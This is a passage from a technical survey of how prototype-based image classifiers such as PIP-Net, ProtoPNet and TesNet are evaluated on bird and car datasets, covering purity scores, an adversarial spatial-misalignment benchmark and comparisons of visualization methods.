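To score a prototype, Nauta and colleagues take the ten photographs that it matches most strongly. They avoided a fixed cut-off because each network measures similarity on its own scale. In each photograph, they check which part centers lie inside a 32-by-32-pixel patch at the position of the best match. In *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) merge the left and right labels for eyes, legs and wings, which reduces CUB's 15 part labels to 12.

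The purity of a prototype $p$ is the share of patches that contain its most frequent part:

$$\text{purity}(p)=\max_i\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x\in T_p}o_p^i(x)$$

Here $T_p$ is the set of ten photographs, and $o_p^i(x)$ is 1 if the patch from photograph $x$ contains the center of part $i$ and 0 otherwise. The network's purity is the average over its relevant prototypes, which in PIP-Net are those with a non-zero weight for at least one class.

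An invented network with three prototypes shows what the score rewards:

| Prototype (invented data) | Part centers inside its ten patches | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| A: matches heads | eye in 7, crown in 6, beak in 3 | 0.7 |
| B: matches crowns in five photographs and tails in the other five | crown in 5, tail in 5 | 0.5 |
| C: matches the yellow outer edge of the wing in all ten | wing in 1 | 0.1 |

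The network's purity is 0.43. Prototype B matches two unrelated parts, but its purity is five times that of prototype C. Prototype C matches the same thing every time but usually misses the labeled center of the wing.

Purity has no threshold, so prototype A contributes 0.7 to the average, whereas a share of 70% would count as zero in the consistency score. Purity also uses the ten strongest matches from any species, while consistency uses every test photograph of one species. The purity patch has a fifth of the area of the 72-pixel box used for consistency, so it is less likely to contain a part by chance.

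### The scores on CUB

Nauta and colleagues report the following averages, with standard deviations across prototypes. Rows marked "pretraining only" describe PIP-Net after its self-supervised stage, before it learns from class labels. ProtoPShare is a pruned version of ProtoPNet.

| Network | Backbone | Purity, training images | Purity, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
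| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.35 ± 0.20 | 0.36 ± 0.21 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 0.43 ± 0.21 | 0.43 ± 0.22 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.46 ± 0.22 |
| PIP-Net, pretraining only | ResNet | 0.29 ± 0.31 | 0.29 ± 0.32 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.63 ± 0.25 | 0.65 ± 0.25 |
| PIP-Net, pretraining only | ConvNeXt | 0.61 ± 0.38 | 0.60 ± 0.38 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.92 ± 0.16 | 0.93 ± 0.15 |

The training and test scores differ by at most 0.02, so the prototypes are about as coherent on new photographs as on the training ones. The averages are fairly precise despite the large standard deviations, because each network has at least 200 prototypes. If we treat the prototypes as independent, the standard error is about 0.015 or less in every row. This doesn't include variation between training runs.

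On average, the most frequent bird part appears in four or five of a prototype's ten patches in ProtoPNet, but in little more than one in ProtoTree. Mixing up bird parts could hardly produce a number that low by itself, since a prototype that alternated evenly between the eye, the wing and the tail would still show each in about three of its ten patches. Many of ProtoTree's patches probably contain no part center, because they show the background or plumage between the labels. For example, one ProtoTree node uses a green leaf to separate catbirds from terns, and its purity would be close to zero even if it matched a leaf every time.

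ProtoPool has lower purity than ProtoPNet, although it has higher consistency on all five backbones in the other benchmark. The difference in scoring rules is a likely reason. Consistency tests a ProtoPool prototype on a single species, while the ten photographs used for purity can come from any of the species that share the prototype. A prototype that matches different parts in different species may therefore lose points only on purity. This explanation is unproven because the two comparisons also differ in patch size and backbone.

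A more accurate network does not necessarily have higher purity either. ProtoPool is the most accurate network in the PIP-Net paper's comparison on CUB, at 85.5% against 84.3% for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt, but its purity is less than half of PIP-Net's.

### One prototype for suns and dogs

Nauta and colleagues attribute the low purity of the older networks to their loss functions. In their clip-art example, either a sun or a dog makes the children happy. ProtoPNet's loss falls if each happy picture has a patch close to a prototype of the "happy" class. Training can achieve this by moving the backbone's vectors for suns and dogs towards the same point, where one prototype matches both. The loss does not penalize this, because class labels don't show whether two patches look alike.

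If a bird species has a red crown and a white wing bar, a single prototype may match both parts, because either one identifies the species. PIP-Net's self-supervised losses address this by training the network to match altered views of the same image patch, whatever the class.

If this account is right, networks with fewer prototypes should be less pure, because each prototype has more to cover. Nauta and colleagues report such a correlation among the older networks, but it is based on only four data points. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes and ProtoPShare has 400, yet their purity is almost equal. ProtoPool and ProtoTree both have 202 prototypes, but their purity differs by 0.22.

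*What Do You See in Common?* (2024), by another team, provides better evidence. It introduces HComP-Net, which arranges its prototypes along the evolutionary tree of 190 CUB species and borrows PIP-Net's self-supervised losses. Removing those losses lowered purity from 0.72 to 0.53 but raised accuracy from 70.0% to 81.6%. Class labels alone therefore produced a better classifier with less coherent prototypes, as the sun-or-dog argument predicts. These purity values are not comparable with those in the PIP-Net paper because HComP-Net uses a stricter measure, which takes ten patches from each species below a branch of the tree and scores each bird part by the lowest share of patches showing it in any of those species.

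In the PIP-Net table, adding class labels after pretraining raised purity from 0.29 to 0.63 with ResNet and from 0.61 to 0.92 with ConvNeXt, so class labels do not harm coherence when the self-supervised losses stay in place. Class labels may improve the prototypes, but they also determine which ones are kept. PIP-Net with ConvNeXt starts with 768 channels and keeps 495, and many of the discarded ones may have matched sky or foliage, which have no part labels.

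Selection could in principle account for the whole increase. If the pretraining average covers all 768 channels and the 273 discarded ones had a purity of zero, the remaining 495 would already have averaged 0.95 before the network saw any labels. The same calculation for ResNet, which keeps 731 of 2,048 channels, gives 0.81. But selection is probably only part of the cause. Nauta and colleagues observed that the last epochs of training mainly improved purity and had less effect on how many weights were zero, which suggests that the surviving prototypes became more coherent.

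### The backbone and the finer grid

PIP-Net's headline purity of 0.92 was measured with a ConvNeXt backbone, while all the older networks in the table use ResNets. With a ResNet, PIP-Net's purity is 0.63, against 0.44 for ProtoPNet. The change of backbone therefore accounts for 0.29 of PIP-Net's 0.48 lead over ProtoPNet.

The backbone matters just as much before PIP-Net learns any classes. Nauta and colleagues note that the ConvNeXt version is already purer at this stage than any of the older networks after full training. But the ResNet version is less pure than ProtoPNet, ProtoPShare and ProtoPool. They suggest that ConvNeXt does better because its first layer divides the image into small patches, it has fewer channels to fill with prototypes, and the last layers of a ResNet preserve location poorly. They did not train ProtoPNet or ProtoPool with a ConvNeXt backbone, which would have shown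 how much the older designs gain from the same change.

Even the comparison between ResNets may be inexact. PIP-Net uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist for the birds. The paper labels ProtoPNet's backbone only as a ResNet, but the accuracy it lists, 79.2%, matches that of ProtoPNet with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-34 in the consistency benchmark. If the purity score comes from that model, PIP-Net had a deeper backbone with more suitable pretraining. The accuracies listed for ProtoPool and ProtoTree match their versions with an iNaturalist ResNet-50, so comparing PIP-Net with them may be fairer. PIP-Net's purity is 0.28 higher than ProtoPool's and 0.50 higher than ProtoTree's.

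PIP-Net also has a finer grid. ProtoPNet's 7-by-7 grid allows 49 patches that do not overlap, while PIP-Net's 28-by-28 grid with ResNet allows 784 overlapping patches about 7 pixels apart. If an eye lies near the border between two of ProtoPNet's cells, the network may match the neighboring cell, and the patch will miss the eye by a few pixels. PIP-Net can match a patch with the eye near the middle, so its finer grid could raise purity even if its prototypes were no more coherent than ProtoPNet's.

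Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, retrained PIP-Net with the standard 7-by-7 grid and measured a purity of 0.35 on training images and 0.34 on test images. That is below ProtoPNet's published score and below the 0.47 of their own network, ProtoQuant. They also restricted how much of the backbone PIP-Net could adjust. Their results table lists the backbone as frozen, but they write that they unfroze its final stage. Either way, the drop combines the effects of a coarser grid and limited training, so it doesn't show how a fully trained PIP-Net would score on the 7-by-7 grid.

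A finer grid is not enough to make prototypes pure. *What Do You See in Common?* reports the same purity, 0.14, for HPnet on a 7 by 7 grid and a 28 by 28 grid. HPnet is an older tree-structured prototype network without PIP-Net's losses. It is a weak classifier, however, with an accuracy of 36% on the coarse grid and 21% on the fine one, so a stronger network might have benefited more from the finer grid.

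Nauta and colleagues designed both the purity metric and PIP-Net, the network that scores best on it. I see no sign that they tuned one to fit the other, but the choice of patch suits PIP-Net. They note that PIP-Net and ProtoTree display a prototype as a single 32-by-32 patch, whereas ProtoPNet displays a larger area. Purity therefore scores PIP-Net on the patch its users see, but scores ProtoPNet on a smaller area than its users see.

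### Beyond the ten best matches

A prototype also contributes to predictions through matches outside its top ten. PIP-Net uses every presence score of at least 0.1. With ConvNeXt, a prediction involves about ten of the 495 prototypes, so an average prototype contributes to roughly 117 of the 5,794 test photographs, and purity covers ten of them. A ProtoPNet prototype belongs to a species with about 29 test photographs. If its best matches come from that species, purity covers about a third of those photographs, which makes it a harder test for ProtoPNet than for PIP-Net.

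Nauta and colleagues note that some PIP-Net prototypes have fewer than ten similar patches in the dataset, so weaker matches fill the rest of the top ten and may lower the purity score.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* used a different measure of part consistency and found less favorable results. ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net all scored low, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead, and a typical prototype corresponded to several concepts across the test set.

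Prototypes with high purity can also have patches that look different to people. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, searched a PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt backbone for prototypes whose patches fall into visually distinct groups, and selected the ten most divided. Their average purity was 0.84, almost twice ProtoPNet's score for the whole network. Yet 18 participants in a CUB user study judged 91.7% of the prototypes selected in this way to be inconsistent. One example combines throats and heads of different colors. Purity can miss such mixtures because part labels record where a patch lies on the bird but not its color or pattern. Michalski and colleagues deliberately chose the worst cases, so the result does not show how common they are.

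Purity can also penalize prototypes that people would easily understand. Nauta and colleagues suggest that some low-scoring prototypes represent a color, such as "anything bright blue", or something that is not a bird part, such as leaves. A bright blue prototype might match a crown in one photograph and a wing in the next, so its purity would be low even though a user could easily name what it detects.

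### Purity on other images

Nauta and colleagues also trained PIP-Net with ConvNeXt on PartImageNet and changed the definition of purity. They used every patch with a presence score above 0.5 instead of ten patches per prototype, and counted a part as present if the patch overlapped the part's outlined area. The average purity was 92%, with 262 prototypes and a classification accuracy of 85%.

This result partly addresses the objection about weaker matches because it covers all the strong ones, and it extends the evidence beyond birds. But it omits matches between 0.1 and 0.5. Overlapping an outlined area is also easier than containing its center, especially for a large part such as an animal's body. Nauta and colleagues scored no other prototype network on PartImageNet, so the 92% is evidence that PIP-Net's prototypes are coherent, but not that they are more coherent than ProtoPNet's.

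*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) applies a related purity measure to mammograms. ProtoPNet has the highest purity when the labels give only the type of abnormality, but PIP-Net has the highest at the next, more detailed level of labels.

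## Localization: does the evidence lie inside the highlighted region?

The consistency, stability and purity scores all measure which bird parts lie inside a box or patch, not whether the pixels there produced the prototype's similarity score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this for ProtoPNet, TesNet, ProtoPool and ProtoTree in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They changed only the pixels outside the highlighted region of each photograph and measured how much the match weakened. If all the evidence lies inside the region, the match should not weaken. They call it *spatial misalignment* when it does.

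### How much of the photograph one grid cell depends on

Each position in the backbone's feature map has a *receptive field*, the set of pixels that can influence its vector. Upsampling treats a cell of the 7-by-7 grid as a summary of the 32-by-32-pixel square beneath it, but the receptive field is much larger. A typical convolutional layer combines each position with its eight neighbors, so it extends the receptive field by one position in each direction. Near the end of a ResNet, neighboring positions are 32 pixels apart in the photograph, so each such layer widens the field by 64 pixels. ResNet-34 has five of these layers, which alone add 320 pixels, more than the width of a 224-pixel photograph.

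*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that the average receptive field covers 100% of the photograph for most backbones in earlier work, including ResNet-34; about 70% for VGG-19; and 52.5% for VGG-16. ProtoPNet's rectangle usually covers only a small part of the area that could have affected the score.

The same paper points out that upsampling ignores how the backbone is built. Suppose a network swapped the rows and columns of its feature map just before comparing it with the prototypes. Max pooling disregards position, so every similarity score and prediction would stay the same, but the rectangle would move to the mirrored position across the diagonal. A match on a bird's tail in the lower left corner would appear in the upper right. Real backbones do not do this, but the example shows that placing the rectangle correctly depends on an assumption about the backbone that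 the calculation does not guarantee.

The heat map can also look more precise than it is. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) notes that any smooth gradient in the overlay probably comes from enlarging such a coarse grid.

Even when the receptive field covers 100% of the image, pixels near the center usually have more influence than those at the edge, so a well-placed rectangle might still contain most of the evidence. *This looks more like that* (2021) argues that even the effective receptive field, the area with appreciable influence, tends to cover large parts of the image. *This actually looks like that* (2024), which builds a prototype network on a backbone with a small receptive field, calls ProtoPNet's explanations unfaithful because the cropped area does not correspond to the receptive field. These arguments from the architecture establish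 that pixels outside the rectangle can affect a match, but measuring the size of the effect requires experiments on trained networks.

### Changing everything outside the rectangle

Sacha and colleagues define misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that any alteration outside the highlighted region could cause. Nobody can try every alteration, so they search for a damaging one with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Huang and colleagues also used for one version of the stability score. For each test photograph, the procedure is as follows:

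1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity score, among the prototypes of all classes.
2. Enlarge its similarity map to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 10% of values.
3. Freeze the pixels inside the rectangle. Change the others in 40 small steps, using the network's gradients to lower the prototype's score.
4. Pass the altered photograph through the network and compare the results with the original ones.

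This rectangle encloses the top 10% of pixels, so it is larger than ProtoPNet's own, which encloses the top 5%. The top 10% is about 5,000 pixels, roughly the area of the 72-by-72-pixel box in the consistency benchmark, and the rectangle is larger still if those pixels are scattered. A larger rectangle leaves the attack fewer pixels to change, so ProtoPNet's original rectangle would probably have shown more misalignment.

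The attack can change the image by at most 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total. PGD usually applies such limits to each pixel value separately. On the rescaled values that networks pretrained on ImageNet receive, 0.4 is about 23 of 255 brightness levels, which is visible but leaves the bird easy to recognize.

Four measures compare the original photograph $x$ with the altered one $\bar x$. In the formulas, $b$ is the rectangle, $g_p$ is the highest similarity score of the attacked prototype $p$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test photographs $X$.

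*Prototypical part Location Change* (PLC) measures how far the rectangle moves. It is one minus the intersection over union of the old and new rectangles:

$$\text{PLC}=1-\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\frac{|b(x)\cap b(\bar x)|}{|b(x)\cup b(\bar x)|}$$

*Prototypical part Activation Change* (PAC) is the share of its similarity score that the prototype loses:

$$\text{PAC}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\frac{g_p(x)-g_p(\bar x)}{g_p(x)}$$

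*Prototypical part Rank Change* (PRC) uses a count $r$ of the prototypes from other classes that score higher than the attacked one:

$$\text{PRC}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\left[r(\bar x)-r(x)\right]$$

The attacked prototype starts with the highest score of all, so $r(x)$ is zero and PRC is the average number of prototypes from other classes that overtake it.

*Accuracy Change* (AC) is the drop in classification accuracy, in percentage points:

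$$\text{AC}=\text{accuracy}(X)-\text{accuracy}(\bar X)$$

where $\bar X$ is the set of altered photographs. Lower values are better on all four measures.

In an invented example, the attack lowers the prototype's score on a photograph from 5.0 to 4.0, seven prototypes of other species now score above 4.0, and the old and new rectangles share 60% of their combined area. This photograph contributes 20% to PAC, 7 to PRC and 40% to PLC. If the attack also changes the network's prediction from the right species to a wrong one, the photograph adds to AC.

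PLC rises quickly with small movements. If a square of 5,000 pixels shifts sideways by one grid cell, its PLC is 62%. An average of 24% could mean that about four in ten rectangles moved by one cell while the rest stayed put, or that all of them moved by about 10 pixels.

### Results on birds

Sacha and colleagues trained each network three times on CUB and averaged the results. The figures after the ± sign are the spread they report.

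| Network | PLC (%) | PRC | PAC (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) | AC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 3.1 | 23.7 ± 2.8 | 76.4 / 68.2 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
| TesNet | 16.0 ± 0.0 | 2.9 ± 0.3 | 3.4 ± 0.3 | 81.6 / 75.8 | 5.8 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 ± 0.8 | 4.5 ± 0.9 | 11.2 ± 1.3 | 80.8 / 76.0 | 4.8 ± 0.1 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 ± 0.3 | 12.7 ± 1.3 | 6.5 ± 0.1 | 82.5 / 70.4 | 12.1 ± 1.0 |

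The score of ProtoPNet's best match falls by almost a quarter on average when only pixels outside its highlighted region change. At least for this network, then, the match also depends on what lies outside the region. In one of the paper's illustrations, a prototype loses 75% of its score.

TesNet has the lowest PLC, PRC and PAC, and ProtoPool has the lowest AC. The worst network depends on the measure. Sacha and colleagues write that ProtoPNet is the most susceptible to misalignment except in location, but ProtoTree also loses about four points more accuracy than ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's rank change exceeds ProtoTree's by less than the spread between training runs.

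ProtoPool's results are the hardest to reconcile because its rectangles move the most but its accuracy falls the least. In the PGD version of Huang and colleagues' stability score, ProtoPool's boxes also contained the same parts after the attack more often than ProtoPNet's did. That attack could change the whole photograph and had a slightly different goal, so the two results do not contradict each other outright.

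The way Sacha and colleagues draw the rectangle may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues center a box of fixed size on the highest point, so weak matches elsewhere cannot affect it. The rectangle in the misalignment test must enclose the top 10% of pixels, which is 5,018 pixels. If only one grid cell has a high value, bilinear enlargement turns it into a bump of at most 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096. The remaining pixels must come from cells with weak matches, which may lie anywhere in the photograph and whose ranking can easily change. ProtoPool's focal similarity rewards narrow peaks, so its rectangles may often stretch to include such cells. In that case, a high PLC would partly reflect changes in the ranking of weak matches while the main peak stayed in place. The published figures are not enough to tell whether this happens, but computing PLC from a fixed box around the peak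 would settle it.

### Which backbone did ProtoTree use?

Sacha and colleagues list ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet, as the backbone in their supplement. The accuracies of ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool are consistent with this, because each is within three points of Huang and colleagues' result for the same model with ResNet-34.

The ProtoTree that reached 82.5% in the misalignment benchmark very probably had a deeper backbone than the other three networks and pretraining much closer to the bird task. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, ProtoTree reached only 70.1% with a ResNet-34, but 82.2% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. Xu-Darme, Chihani and colleagues (2023) trained ProtoTree with the original code and default settings and reached 83.1% with a ResNet-50.

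If so, ProtoTree's results combine the effects of the tree and the backbone. Its high AC, for instance, might come from the tree, where one wrong turn can send a photograph to the leaves of a different species, or equally from features that are easier to attack. Only a comparison on the same backbone could separate these explanations, and until someone runs one, ProtoTree's position in the table is weak evidence about its design.

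### Cars, and a backbone with a smaller receptive field

Because the test needs no part labels, Sacha and colleagues also ran it on Stanford Cars for ProtoPNet and TesNet. They also retrained both networks on CUB with VGG-16.

| Data and backbone | Network | PLC (%) | PRC | PAC (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) | AC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | ProtoPNet | 35.3 | 6.4 | 28.4 | 88.1 / 78.1 | 10.0 |
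| Stanford Cars | TesNet | 15.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 91.8 / 86.6 | 5.2 |
| CUB, VGG-16 | ProtoPNet | 17.9 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 71.0 / 64.9 | 6.1 |
| CUB, VGG-16 | TesNet | 15.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 79.3 / 72.6 | 6.7 |

The AC of 6.1 for ProtoPNet with VGG-16 is the difference between the two accuracies. The paper prints 4.8 ± 0.1, which is the same as ProtoPool's value on ResNet-34 and looks like a copying error.

ProtoPNet's rectangles move further and its best match loses more of its score on cars than on birds, while TesNet's results barely differ between the two datasets. TesNet's advantage in PLC grows from 8 points on birds to 20 on cars. These results provide evidence about explanations on Stanford Cars, not just accuracy, but they cover only two of the five networks.

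Changing ProtoPNet's backbone affects its PRC and PAC more than changing the dataset does, but affects its PLC less. Switching from ResNet-34 to VGG-16 lowers its PRC from 13.5 to 1.2 and its PAC from 23.7% to 7.0%. ProtoPNet with VGG-16 therefore has a lower PRC than TesNet with ResNet-34, although its PLC and PAC are still higher. When both use VGG-16, TesNet still scores better on all three measures, but by only 0.3 in PRC and 2.9 points in PLC.

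Sacha and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from VGG's narrower receptive field. The averages of 52.5% for VGG-16 and 100% for ResNet-34 fit this explanation, since a smaller field gives the attack fewer pixels that can affect the match. But the two backbones differ in other ways, and ProtoPNet is 5.4 points less accurate with VGG-16, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the receptive field.

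TesNet's accuracy does not follow the same pattern. With VGG-16, the attack removes only 1.0% of the best match's score, yet TesNet loses 6.7 points of accuracy, slightly more than with ResNet-34. A 1% drop in one score can hardly change that many predictions, so most of the loss must come from other prototypes, which may be well aligned. If the best match is on the head, for example, the attack can alter the wings and tail. A wing prototype then loses its match, as it should, because the wing itself has changed. AC therefore includes ordinary vulnerability to adversarial changes as well as misalignment. Of the four measures, PAC comes closest to testing the rectangle alone.

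### Scores on different scales

PAC has a weakness of its own, because it compares relative drops in scores that the networks compute with different formulas. Suppose that the attack moves the nearest grid vector from a squared distance of 0.02 from the prototype to a squared distance of 0.05. The same movement produces very different drops:

| Similarity formula | Score before | Score after | Relative drop |
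|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet: log-ratio of distances | 3.93 | 3.04 | 23% |
| ProtoTree: exp(−d) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 8% |
| TesNet: inner product, if the grid vector has length one | 0.990 | 0.975 | 1.5% |

ProtoPNet's formula rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, so a small movement away from a close match removes a large share of the score, whereas an inner product is almost flat near its maximum. The measured PAC values on CUB, 23.7% for ProtoPNet, 6.5% for ProtoTree and 3.4% for TesNet, are in the same order as the drops in this invented case. This does not prove that the attack moved the vectors equally far in all three networks, since distances in different networks' feature spaces are not directly comparable and TesNet's grid vectors need not have length one. But the sevenfold difference in PAC between ProtoPNet and TesNet is not evidence that ProtoPNet's matches depend seven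 times as much on pixels outside the highlighted region.

Sacha and colleagues credit TesNet's robustness mainly to its inner-product similarity, since removing its special loss terms made little difference. Another possible explanation, based on the calculation above, is that the formula turns the same movement into a smaller percentage. PLC and PRC help decide between the two because they depend mostly on the order of the scores within a network, which would not change if the formula only compressed every score. TesNet clearly outperforms ProtoPNet on both measures with ResNet-34, so compression cannot be the whole explanation.

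PRC permits this comparison because ProtoPNet and TesNet start with the same number of prototypes, 2,000 on the birds. ProtoPool and ProtoTree have about 202, which leaves far fewer rivals that could overtake the attacked prototype. Dividing each network's PRC by its number of prototypes changes ProtoPNet's position:

| Network | PRC on CUB | Approximate number of prototypes | PRC as a share of prototypes |
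|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 2.9 | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 13.5 | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| ProtoPool | 4.5 | 202 | 2.2% |
| ProtoTree | 12.7 | 202 | 6.3% |

Using shares moves ProtoPNet from last place to second, while TesNet still leads and ProtoPool stays ahead of ProtoTree. The shares are not a perfect correction either, because only prototypes with scores close to the top matter, and many of ProtoPNet's 2,000 may never score that high. PRC is also harder to interpret for networks with shared prototypes. Its formula counts rival prototypes from other classes, but a ProtoPool prototype can belong to several species, and a ProtoTree prototype belongs to a node rather than a class.

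### What an attack can show about faithfulness

Despite these problems, the misalignment test is closer to a test of faithfulness than the scores based on part labels, because Sacha and colleagues alter the photograph and observe whether the prototype's score changes. A prototype whose box always lands on the head but whose score depends on the color of the back could do well on the part-based scores, but its own score would probably fall a lot in the misalignment test. On a poster about the benchmark, Sacha and colleagues say they study misalignment between the explanations and the networks' "actual inference mechanism", which is very close to the definition of faithfulness.

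The results also show that coherence does not guarantee alignment. On ResNet-34, ProtoPool's consistency is more than twice ProtoPNet's, but its rectangles move further under attack. TesNet does well on both measures.

However, the attack measures how easily outside pixels can disturb a match, not how much they contributed to it. If a prototype's score in the original photograph came entirely from the head, an unnatural pattern in the sky could still reach the same grid vector through the receptive field and lower the score. A rectangle around the head would then mark the right evidence for the original match, although the user would be wrong to think that nothing else could affect the score. A high PAC therefore refutes the claim that only the contents of the rectangle matter, but it doesn't show whether the rectangle contains most of what mattered in an ordinary photograph.

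The measured effect is a lower bound on the misalignment that Sacha and colleagues define, because PGD follows gradients and may miss a more damaging change. TesNet's 3.4% means that this attack did little harm to the best match, but a stronger attack, or one designed for an inner product, might do more.

The benchmark also tests only the best match in each photograph, whereas a ProtoPNet explanation lists up to ten prototypes of the predicted species. ProtoPNet's score is most sensitive to changes in distance for the best match. The increase of 0.03 in squared distance in the example above lowers the score of a close match by 23%. For a weaker match with a squared distance of 0.31, like the one between the clay-colored sparrow and the Brewer's sparrow prototype, the same increase lowers the score by about 5%. An average over all the prototypes in an explanation could therefore be much lower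 than 23.7%, unless attacks on weaker matches move the vectors further.

For ProtoTree, the best match may not be important to the prediction. The procedure picks the highest-scoring node in the whole tree, but a photograph's most probable path passes through only about eight nodes. If the selected node is not on that path, the test measures the alignment of a prototype that the explanation would not show the user.

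Sacha and colleagues discuss PIP-Net as a related network but don't include it in their results, and their procedure would need some changes to suit it. With ConvNeXt, each PIP-Net prototype has a map of 676 positions, most of them ideally close to zero. The top 10% would contain about 68 positions, many with no real match, so the rectangle could cover a large and arbitrary part of the photograph. The natural region to freeze would be the single 32-by-32-pixel patch that PIP-Net shows its users. PAC would also need careful interpretation, because a presence score near 1 has passed through a softmax and may barely change until the attack is strong enough to favor another channel.

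Every result in the benchmark depends on a rectangle drawn by upsampling, so a high value can have two causes. The prototype may use evidence from all over the photograph, or it may use a small area that the rectangle misses. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) reverses the test by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the similarity score falls. In one example, the evidence lay in a small area that upsampling missed. Deleting the pixels chosen by upsampling had little or no effect on the score, while deleting the 1% of the image chosen by another method reduced it to 2% of its original value.

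## Drawing the same prototypes with another visualization method

SmoothGrad, which uses the network's gradients, found the evidence in that example. PRP, which traces the similarity score back through the network, needed to mark only 0.5% of the image to achieve the same drop. One photograph cannot show how often upsampling misses the evidence, so *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) used upsampling, SmoothGrad and PRP to draw many matches from the same trained ProtoPNets and ProtoTrees. The prototypes, similarity scores and predictions stay the same, so any difference between two pictures of the same match comes from the visualization method.

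### From a similarity score back to the pixels

Upsampling uses only the similarity map, not the weights of the backbone. ProtoPNet enlarges the whole map, while ProtoTree first sets every position except the best match to zero, so its picture shows a single blob around one grid cell. With either method, two networks with the same similarity map would get the same picture even if they had computed the map from different pixels.

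A gradient-based method measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. It starts from the highest score in the map, $s$, and works backward through the backbone to find the derivative of $s$ with respect to each pixel value $x_i$. Single gradients are noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over several copies of the photograph with random noise $\xi_n$ added. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies and multiplied the average by the pixel value, a step known as gradient times input:

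$$R_i=x_i\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}(x+\xi_n)$$

If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, this product would equal each pixel's contribution. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, so the product only approximates that contribution.

PRP divides up the score itself. *This looks more like that* introduced it as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining a network's predictions. PRP has three steps:

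1. Assign the whole similarity score to the grid position of the best match, and zero to every other position.
2. Divide the score among the channels of the vector at that position, with larger shares for channels whose values are closer to the prototype's.
3. Pass these shares backward through the backbone, layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its positive contribution to the next layer, until the whole score lies on the pixels.

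In the second step, channel $c$ receives

$$R_c=\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_k\gamma_k+\epsilon}\,s,\qquad \gamma_c=\frac{1}{(z_c-p_c)^2+\epsilon}$$

where $z_c$ and $p_c$ are the channel's values in the grid vector and the prototype. Suppose that the vectors have only three channels, with squared differences of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. ProtoPNet's formula gives a score of 2.30. If we ignore the small constant $\epsilon$, the channels receive 2.07, 0.21 and 0.02 of it, so the closest channel gets 90%. A channel with values near zero in both vectors can also get a large share, although it may record only that both images lack some feature. The third step leaves out negative contributions, so a PRP map does not show which pixels weakened the match.

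The three methods can disagree because upsampling shows where the match sits in the grid, gradients show which pixels the score is sensitive to, and PRP shows how the score is divided among the pixels. Unlike a single enlarged grid cell, PRP can mark several separate areas for one match. On a stop sign with a yellow square stuck to it, one prototype's PRP map highlights both the square and the letters "ST".

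### A planted artefact

*This looks more like that* uses the yellow square to check the drawings against the network's behavior. The researchers added the square to every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs and trained a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone on it. The network then recognized every stop sign with the square but only 6.5% of those without it, so it had clearly learned the square.

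In the upsampled maps, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes appeared to have partly learned the square. Removing these two cut accuracy on the marked signs from 100% to 21.6%. When the researchers then retrained the last layer, which only reweights the remaining prototypes, accuracy recovered to 88.8%, so the other eight must have carried information about the square that upsampling did not show.

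In a second network, only half of the training signs had the square. Upsampling again linked two prototypes to the square, and removing them left accuracy on marked signs at 100%. The PRP maps fit this result much better, because they highlight the square for all ten prototypes, though more weakly for three.

The accuracies do not depend on any visualization, so they are a good check on both methods. However, the experiment covers only one of the five networks, and its artefact, a bright square on traffic signs in five broad classes, is easier to separate out than the parts of a bird.

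### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran their test on birds and cars. For each match, they ranked the pixels by importance according to one drawing method and blackened the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to 2%. After each step, they divided the new similarity score at the original grid position by the old one. They then averaged these ratios for each match. An average near 1 means blackening the pixels made almost no difference, so the method had marked the wrong ones.

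Two percent of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one cell in a 7-by-7 grid. The researchers stopped there because heavily blackened images look nothing like the training data, and a network may respond to them unexpectedly. They also included a baseline that ranks pixels at random.

In each cell below, the first number is the average for the prototypes' own training images, and the second is the average for matches in test photographs. Lower numbers are better.

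| Network, backbone and data | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped birds | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
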